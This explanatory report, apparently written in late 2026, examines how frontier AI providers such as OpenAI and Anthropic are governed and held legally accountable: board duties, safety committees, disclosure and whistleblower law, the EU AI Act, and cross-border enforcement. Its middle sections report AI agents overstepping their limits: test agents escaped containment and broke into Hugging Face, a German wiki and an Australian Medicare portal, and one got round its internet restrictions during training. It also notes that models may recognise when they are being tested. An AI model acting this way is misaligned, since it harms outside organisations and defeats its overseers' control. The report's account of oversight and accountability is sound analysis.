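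A public benefit corporation has a wider purpose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic says its structure is meant to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit. But under the Delaware statute, directors owe those affected people no duty. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that value, 2% would cost $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold now applies, which is about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83.

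Those shareholders would probably still lose, because the statute protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. The form mainly helps a board that wants to be cautious, since it allows the board to put safety first but gives the hospital no way to require it. Anthropic warns investors that its purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* An investor who bought shares after that warning would struggle to sue over a delay.

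### When directors ignore a danger

The main way to hold directors personally liable for a company's disaster comes from a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. The judge held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. He called a claim that directors failed in this duty "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a claimant to win on.

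Delaware's Supreme Court later defined two versions of the claim. Shareholders can show that the directors made no effort to set up a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, the directors must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were failing to do their job. The usual charter protection does not cover bad faith.

Most claims fail before trial. The claim belongs to the company, so shareholders have to explain in detail why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue its own members. They can inspect some board records first, but they must do this before they can question witnesses. Claims also fail because nearly every large company can produce a policy, a committee and some minutes as evidence of an oversight system. If that system existed but worked badly, the directors were at most careless.

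*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known exception. Three people died after Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria. Its managers had received alarming test results, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report such results to it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Blue Bell argued that it was subject to government food-safety rules and inspections, but the court held that this did not show the board itself had tried to oversee safety, which was essential to the business. The case settled for $60 million. A similar claim against Boeing's directors, after two crashes killed 346 people, settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

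Catastrophic misuse is probably as central a risk for a frontier provider as listeria is for an ice-cream maker. But a provider that publishes a safety framework, as California requires, and has a board committee on safety is unlikely to lose on the first version of the claim. Shareholders have a better chance with the second. Suppose Anthropic's safety team told the board in writing that a new model would write computer worms for anyone who asked, and the minutes showed that the board approved the release without discussing the warning. The shareholders would have a strong case. If the board had discussed the warning and heard that classifiers would stop most such requests before approving the release, it would probably win, even if the classifiers failed a week later.

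Delaware courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty where the company broke no law. In 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds over an attack in which hackers used the company's software to get into its customers' systems. He treated how much a company spends to protect itself from criminals as an ordinary business decision. Directors of an AI company whose model helped a criminal could make much the same argument.

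The frontier AI statutes weaken that argument. Directors may not knowingly let their company break the law, even if the profit exceeds the fine. So a board couldn't lawfully skip California's transparency report, even if an hour's delay would cost the company more than the $1 million penalty. Shareholders who sued would still have to show a loss, which in that example might be only the penalty. But if the company ignored its own framework and a catastrophe followed, the directors could be liable for the company's whole loss.

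Executives owe similar duties. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that officers must also report serious problems within their own areas of responsibility. A head of security who hid a theft of model weights from the board could be liable, but either the board would have to sue or shareholders would have to overcome the same obstacles.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

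OpenAI's board had unusual formal power over its chief executive. It was the board of a nonprofit that controlled the whole business, so investors could not vote it out. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and investors demanded his return. Four days later he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

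The board could dismiss Altman without anyone's permission. But if it had refused to reinstate him, it might have ended up controlling a company with computers, contracts and almost no staff. The employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

The 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is weaker evidence that safety boards are powerless than people often claim, because an independent review found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety. Staff who revolt over the dismissal of a popular chief executive might still accept a month's delay to a model. But a board can enforce its decisions only if it can remove an executive who defies it, and OpenAI's board could not make the removal last.

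### Who can stop a release at OpenAI now

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the equity but appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, most of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

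- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings.
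- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company.

A San Francisco court can hear disputes over OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general, and OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without his consent. Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, the foundation's directors also owe duties to the public. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If OpenAI abolished the safety committee, either attorney general could object in court. But the memorandum neither lets California's attorney general halt a model himself nor requires the committee to halt one.

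Most releases never get that far. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal group assesses the model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates then decides. If the committee disagrees, it has to step in.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay of a model twice. He said its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports this testimony and finds it encouraging. When OpenAI restructured, a critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this claim,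 but it does not show which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long.

The committee may struggle to find problems that management does not bring to it. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff to help with oversight. OpenAI has also never publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee has the right to approve. According to the critics' website *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the company's board. The other nine also oversee the company's business, but are supposed to disregard profit when they consider safety.

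### Anthropic's trust and the founder-controlled companies

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the company's seven directors. The seven co-founders control the election of the other three through a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

The trust cannot itself stop a release or dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. It would have to persuade or replace the directors it had elected, who would then have to outvote the rest of the board. In early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust's three directors could therefore have lost to Amodei and two other directors.

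It is also unclear who makes the final decision on a model. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on releases. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board does have a safety and risk committee, and its two members when Anthropic made its filing public were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official.

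Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, so they do not depend on the company for reappointment. Anthropic announced that the newest is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. He has made unpopular decisions in a crisis, but he would probably have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and reads the filing as letting the founders overrule it if employees support them. If he is right, an alliance like the one that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 would have a formal way to overrule the trust.

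The founders can lose the special share that gives them their power. According to International Business Times, if the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share lapses. The trust would then have no comparable rival for control.

Google, Meta and xAI have no equivalent of the foundation or the trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares to those of Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies, but those companies have no independent trust that chooses most of the board.

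| Provider | Who can choose most of the board | Who normally decides on a release | Who could overrule that decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Altman or someone he designates | The foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear from the prospectus | A majority of the board |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares in its parent, Alphabet, with extra votes | Management | Alphabet's board |
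| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Management, which he leads | The board, which he can replace |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through its parent, SpaceX | Management, which he leads | SpaceX's board, which he can replace |

Page and Brin no longer run Google day to day, so they could overrule the people who do. At Meta and xAI, however, the person most likely to want a release also controls who sits on the board. SpaceX is a Texas company, and Texas lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the shares, for suing directors on the company's behalf. If SpaceX set the minimum at 3%, very few investors could bring a case like *Marchand*.

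### What companies put in writing

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the commitments in 12 companies' published safety frameworks (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

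The median score for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision, was 20%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. Only Anthropic described a role like a chief risk officer in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had a veto.

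These scores measure companies' documents, which may not match their practice. A large listed company almost certainly has internal auditors even if its AI framework never mentions them, and a company with an excellent framework might ignore it. The benchmark comes largely from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, so companies might reasonably dispute the criteria. The scores are still useful for judging legal accountability, because SB 53 holds a company to the framework it wrote.

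Companies can respond by committing to less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California and EU law. The coalition Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The older document provides for work with outside testers and calls for a halt to further development when a model reaches a critical level of capability. The new one says that OpenAI "may" seek outside input and does not call for a halt. If the coalition is right, California cannot enforce the stricter promises in the older document.

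*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler test. It asks every company who inside the company can stop a model, who outside checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. The paper would accept a company's admission that it has never stopped anything.

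OpenAI comes fairly close on the first question, while Anthropic's prospectus does not clearly name the person who decides. At OpenAI, Altman or his designate decides and Kolter's committee can object. The conditions date from October 2025. The committee has formally requested two delays, but the number of delays is a poor measure of safety because a committee that receives only safe models should delay none. Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer to count the decisions that changed after being challenged.

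The paper also proposes that companies record, before a release, who challenged it, who approved it, and how the approver answered any warning. Shareholders would find this record very useful because it would show whether directors had ignored a danger, which also gives a company's lawyers a good reason to oppose it. The paper asks only for voluntary publication at first, and it accepts that a record cannot make anyone accountable unless it leads to consequences.

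### What a stock market listing adds

When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to describe its risks to investors. Its 93 pages of risks included "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic admitted that models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also said that models may recognise when they are being tested, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

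Some of the warnings concern access. Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that customer verification varies by access channel, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. This variation matters partly because Anthropic never sees the prompts that customers send through Amazon Bedrock.

Investors can sue if a filing like this contains a materially false statement or omits something important. Those who bought shares under the filing do not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Directors and the executives who signed it are also liable unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports that the offering included 980 million shares. If Anthropic had hidden a serious danger and its shares fell from $83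 to $50 when the truth came out, the loss would be $33 per share, or about $32 billion in total. The award would be smaller if part of the fall had another cause or some buyers had already sold. Even a tenth of $32 billion would be more than 3,000 times California's largest penalty for one violation.

Warning investors about a risk does not always protect a company from being sued. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let investors sue Alphabet for describing security failures as merely possible when, they alleged, it already knew of one. The same reasoning would make it risky for Anthropic to warn that its models might break into other systems without mentioning the times they already had.

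These rules discourage companies from hiding a danger, but not necessarily from creating it. An investor who buys shares after reading that a model could cause a catastrophe has little basis for a claim if the catastrophe happens and they lose money. The hospital cannot sue under these rules because it did not buy shares. In a case like *Marchand*, shareholders could use the filing to show that directors who signed it knew about a risk, but would still need evidence that the directors ignored it.

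OpenAI does not plan to list its shares until next year, so outsiders have no public prospectus that shows what the company considers dangerous. Its investors can already sue for fraud, but they must prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

### Employees who speak up

Employees are often the first to know about a problem, but a board can respond only if it hears their warning. In late September OpenAI delayed a new model over security concerns its researchers raised, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

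That autumn OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The three published a letter in which they had urged the board and safety committees to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to their safety concerns and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. Nobody has publicly identified the information they allegedly shared, so it is hard to say who is right.

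California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report concerns to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over them or the problem. A letter to the board could qualify if the danger it described was serious enough. The law does not list outside safety organisations, so an employee who sends one the same evidence has a much weaker claim to protection.

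Federal law adds little whistleblower protection for most safety concerns. It protects staff of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, when they report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency. This helps an employee who knows the company lied to investors about a model, but not one who thinks an honestly described model is too dangerous. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would directly cover reports of AI dangers.

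### The White House Accord

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press. A company that broke its commitment to appoint an auditor would not be breaking the law.

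The accord could still have some indirect legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it could act against a provider that falsely advertised an independent safety audit. A listed company that made the same false claim to investors could face a securities suit. A company can avoid both risks by not claiming to comply with the accord.

A company with an active board safety committee is unlikely to lose a claim that its board had no oversight system. But the committee's papers would show what the directors knew, so they would find it harder to ignore a warning and later claim they didn't know about it.

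On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented this as meeting its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo's terms give its assessors some independence from OpenAI. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Releasing a model against Apollo's advice could therefore embarrass OpenAI, but OpenAI would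 still decide whether to release it.

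## Has any provider been held to account when its agents broke into other systems?

OpenAI signed those agreements after its agents and Anthropic's had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Several authorities have since questioned the companies, and by early December the European Commission was planning formal proceedings against both. But no fine, binding order or court judgment had been reported over any of the break-ins. The largest changes came from the companies themselves, which paused some of their training.

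In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their own models could hack. No customer was involved, so customer verification would not have prevented either one. Neither company was a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, because there was no outside wrongdoer to refuse. This should make accountability easier, since investigators did not have to trace an anonymous criminal and both companies admitted that the agents were theirs.

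### Who discovered the break-ins

OpenAI's test began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the filters that normally stop them from hacking. The agents got out of the test environment, and from 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, one of the evaluators that OpenAI later signed up, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

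Hugging Face detected the intrusion, told law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own. According to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*, OpenAI said it became aware of the intrusion only after Hugging Face's announcement. If the agents had broken into a small firm with no security team, OpenAI might have found out much later or not at all.

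Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of what had happened at OpenAI, and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the live systems of three organisations. KultureGeek reports that a configuration error at Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models, had left the models with real internet access. Anthropic disclosed the three incidents on 30 July, but the tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

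In the third case, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had been inside a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government in September.

| Incident | Who disclosed it | Delay | Authority asking about it | Sanction so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Eight days from the end of the attack to OpenAI's disclosure | European Commission, US Senate | None reported |
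| Anthropic models in three organisations, from April | Anthropic on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest | European Commission | None reported |
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, to the government in September | OpenAI had known since August | Australian Parliament | None reported |

The Medicare delay is the hardest to excuse because OpenAI already knew about the portal. In the other two cases, most of the delay occurred because the companies didn't know what their agents had done.

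The law did little to speed up these disclosures. According to Mondaq's article, data-protection rules apply to the victim of an attack whether an agent or a human carried it out, so Hugging Face may have had to report a breach of personal data. The duties of the company behind the agents are less clear. California's SB 53 generally treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

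### The American and Australian inquiries

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, the break-ins cannot have prompted it, though they have presumably given investigators more to ask about.

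The FTC's powers are not well suited to these cases because it usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It more often obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company later violates that order.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September specifically about OpenAI and Hugging Face. A Senate committee can demand documents and testimony, but it cannot punish a company for a break-in. Even if his bill with Chris Murphy passed, its criminal penalties could not apply to an attack that had already happened.

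An Australian parliamentary hearing discussed the Medicare case. The hearing has the same limit, because legislators can question a company and recommend new laws but cannot fine it for entering a government portal.

Criminal investigators could do more. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) says the FBI became involved. But hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, and OpenAI maintains that it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions a Hugging Face lawsuit, but such cases can take years to reach a judgment.

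### What the European Commission asked, and when

On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about the incidents before disclosing them publicly that month, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the Commission gained its powers to investigate and fine providers under the AI Act.

The AI Office almost certainly sent its first requests for information on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. His firm represents AI providers in dealings with the AI Office, so he was in a good position to know, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the requests went out that week. A legal note on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. That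 date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places the post on the following weekend, and 29 August was a Saturday.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. One asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with the rules on copyright and training data. The other went to some developers of the most advanced models. According to Euractiv, it asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Virkkunen as saying that the security questions also covered whether models ran in environments they could not escape.

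These questions were relevant to the break-ins, but none was about what had happened in any of them. They were sent as the mildest kind of formal demand, and Mätzler reports that each request was titled "Simple request for information". Euractiv explains that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed for the first time that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received requests for information, along with several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The same day, the Commission held a special meeting of the scientific panel that advises it on the AI Act, about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that the AI Office sent the requests to OpenAI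 and Anthropic because it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

The questions about the break-ins themselves are harder to date. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission contacted both companies about them in October. But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that she had sent specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her date is probably the better one for the formal questions, since she was speaking on the record about something three days old. Some of the October reports may describe the August requests, because the topics she listed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October were the same as in those requests. KultureGeek reports that each company had received two requests and that both had replied by 24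 November, which fits one general request in August and one about the incidents in November.

The November questions covered how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

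On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Even if they opened in December, that would be almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

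### Does the AI Act cover a model under test?

The companies have a serious argument that the Act does not apply, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, calls the attack the most consequential AI security incident to date but concludes that this exemption probably puts it outside the Act's reporting rules. The duties in Article 55 apply once a model is on the market, and according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it never released.

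A Commission official gave the opposite view in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it considers that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. This view is appealing because a company could otherwise avoid the Act by calling something a test while its agents were attacking other people's servers.

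Article 2(8) does not mention models that escape, and its wording gives the official only limited help. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the official could argue that this exclusion applies because Hugging Face's servers were real. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, carried out to gather data about how a system performs. OpenAI could reply that it ran a laboratory test that accidentally went wrong, not a trial of that kind.

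The Commission has better arguments that do not depend on the escape. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as DIGITAL SME, a trade association for small technology companies, points out. OpenAI therefore owed Article 55 duties for that model, whatever the status of the other, unreleased one. It could still argue that the unreleased model did most of the damage. Anthropic may find that argument harder to make because, according to Anadolu Agency, the models in its incidents included Opus 4.7, which it sells to the public, although some of the tests may have taken place before that model's release.

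Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the Commission would have to show that the company had planned its tests badly, for example by giving agents with their filters off a possible route to the internet, but not that the Act covered the attack itself. The companies would answer that the duty covers development risks only for models already on the market, because otherwise the exemption for research would mean very little.

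*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act can also cover models that never go on sale. The Act's preamble gives this some support, because it treats some models used only inside a company as being on the market. Internal use stays outside the rules only if it isn't essential to providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect the rights of people in the EU. If OpenAI used its research model to help build commercial ones, the Commission might argue that the model fails the first condition. If the attackers reached Europeans' personal data, it might fail the second. But a preamble only helps to interpret the articles, and a court might not let it override an express exemption.

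The duties on providers began to apply in 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to Tech Policy Press. The companies could also object, then, to a fine for something that happened in April or July, when nobody had the power to impose one. The Commission could avoid much of this objection by concentrating on what the companies have done since 2 August, including how they revised their risk assessments after the break-ins.

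Its case therefore looks strongest on released models and poor planning, and weakest on the claim that an exempt model loses its exemption by escaping. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this, and it can do so only if the Commission makes a decision that one of the companies challenges.

Even if the Commission wins, some incidents would still have no reporting deadline. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face but that future incidents may not qualify. This could happen with incidents like the one at a German wiki, which OpenAI's agents took over. TNW reports that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. The code of practice that OpenAI has signed gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the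 environment. It has no obvious deadline for agents that do something unintended without causing damage. OpenAI reported the wiki incident anyway, though it isn't clear under which duty.

### Why the companies paused

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The two-week pause applied to the training that prepares its newest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. The OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) links the pause to the attack and reports that OpenAI strengthened its security and monitoring. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had stopped outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

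None of the official inquiries ordered these steps. OpenAI announced its first pause six days before the Commission sent its first requests and several weeks before Hawley opened his inquiry. Fear of regulators may still have contributed. The Commission had been in contact with both companies since July, and the order against Fable in June had shown how suddenly a government could act.

OpenAI also had a simpler reason to stop. Its agents had worked their way through its own research systems before they reached Hugging Face, so it needed better containment to protect itself. Hugging Face was also putting public pressure on OpenAI. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and to release the details of the hack.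 On 26 August OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood, published reports on the attack, which at least partly met the second request.

The first pause did not solve the problem. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI allowed its largest training run to go ahead, an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused nearly all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this second pause to other incidents over the summer, in which agents probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused because of the agents' behaviour, not because a regulator demanded it.

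Official pressure has mainly produced information. If Euronews is right that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, the Commission needed its formal powers to get more. The replies of 24 November might eventually lead to a fine or a binding commitment, but as far as outsiders can tell, neither company had changed how it tested its models as a result by early December.

The US government had Fable withdrawn within hours over a jailbreak that was not known to have hurt anyone, yet there is no report of any government ordering OpenAI or Anthropic to do anything after their agents broke into real organisations. One reason is that the order against Fable restricted who could receive the model. A similar order in July would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the attack but let OpenAI's American staff continue the same tests. To stop the tests, a government would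 need power over how a provider uses a model on its own servers. For now OpenAI decides this itself, and it said in September that it would resume training when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

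## How far can a state reach a provider based abroad?

The European Commission may soon open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, but both companies have their headquarters in the United States. A state can usually make rules for a foreign provider, and its courts can often hear a case against one. Enforcing those rules or a court's judgment is much harder unless the provider has money, staff or machines in that state, or wants to keep its customers there.

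### Rules, courts and enforcement

Lawyers distinguish between a state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction), to hear cases (adjudicative jurisdiction) and to enforce the law (enforcement jurisdiction). Suppose an American company with no office in Europe runs a model on servers in Virginia and sells access to law offices in Berlin. The EU can regulate those sales because the customers are in the EU. A German court can probably hear a claim from a Berlin landlord who lost money through a forged lease, but a German bailiff cannot shut down the servers in Virginia.

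The usual authority for that limit is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The Permanent Court of International Justice left states fairly free to make rules about what happens abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The bailiff could still seize anything the company owned in Germany, such as money in a Frankfurt bank account.

If the provider has nothing to seize locally, whoever is owed the money has to ask an American court to collect it. American courts often enforce foreign judgments that award money to a private claimant, if the foreign court had a fair basis for hearing the case. They traditionally refuse to collect another country's fines or taxes. The landlord's damages could therefore be easier to collect in Virginia than a much larger fine from the Commission.

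### A representative inside the border

Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Before placing a model on that market, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the EU that regulators can deal with. Friedl (2025) finds the same arrangement in several other EU laws, including those on data protection, online platforms and medical devices.

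Article 54, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to check that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for 10 years, and give the AI Office the information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can deal with the representative instead of the provider on any compliance matter. A representative with reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why. Providers of free and open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses systemic risk.

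This gives the Commission an address and a set of documents, but nothing to seize. Article 54 does not make the representative pay the provider's fines, and the representative cannot switch off the model. The duty to resign could alert the AI Office to a problem early. But the provider chooses the representative and normally pays it, so the representative has a commercial reason not to look closely for problems. If it does resign, the Commission loses its contact inside the EU just when it needs one.

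Mätzler, whose firm does this work, says the AI Office took a very cooperative approach before August but now expects providers to have appointed a representative.

South Korea has a similar rule in its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign AI company without a Korean office may have to appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of three tests:

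- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year

A company may also need one if it has paid a fine for ignoring a suspension or corrective order from the science ministry.

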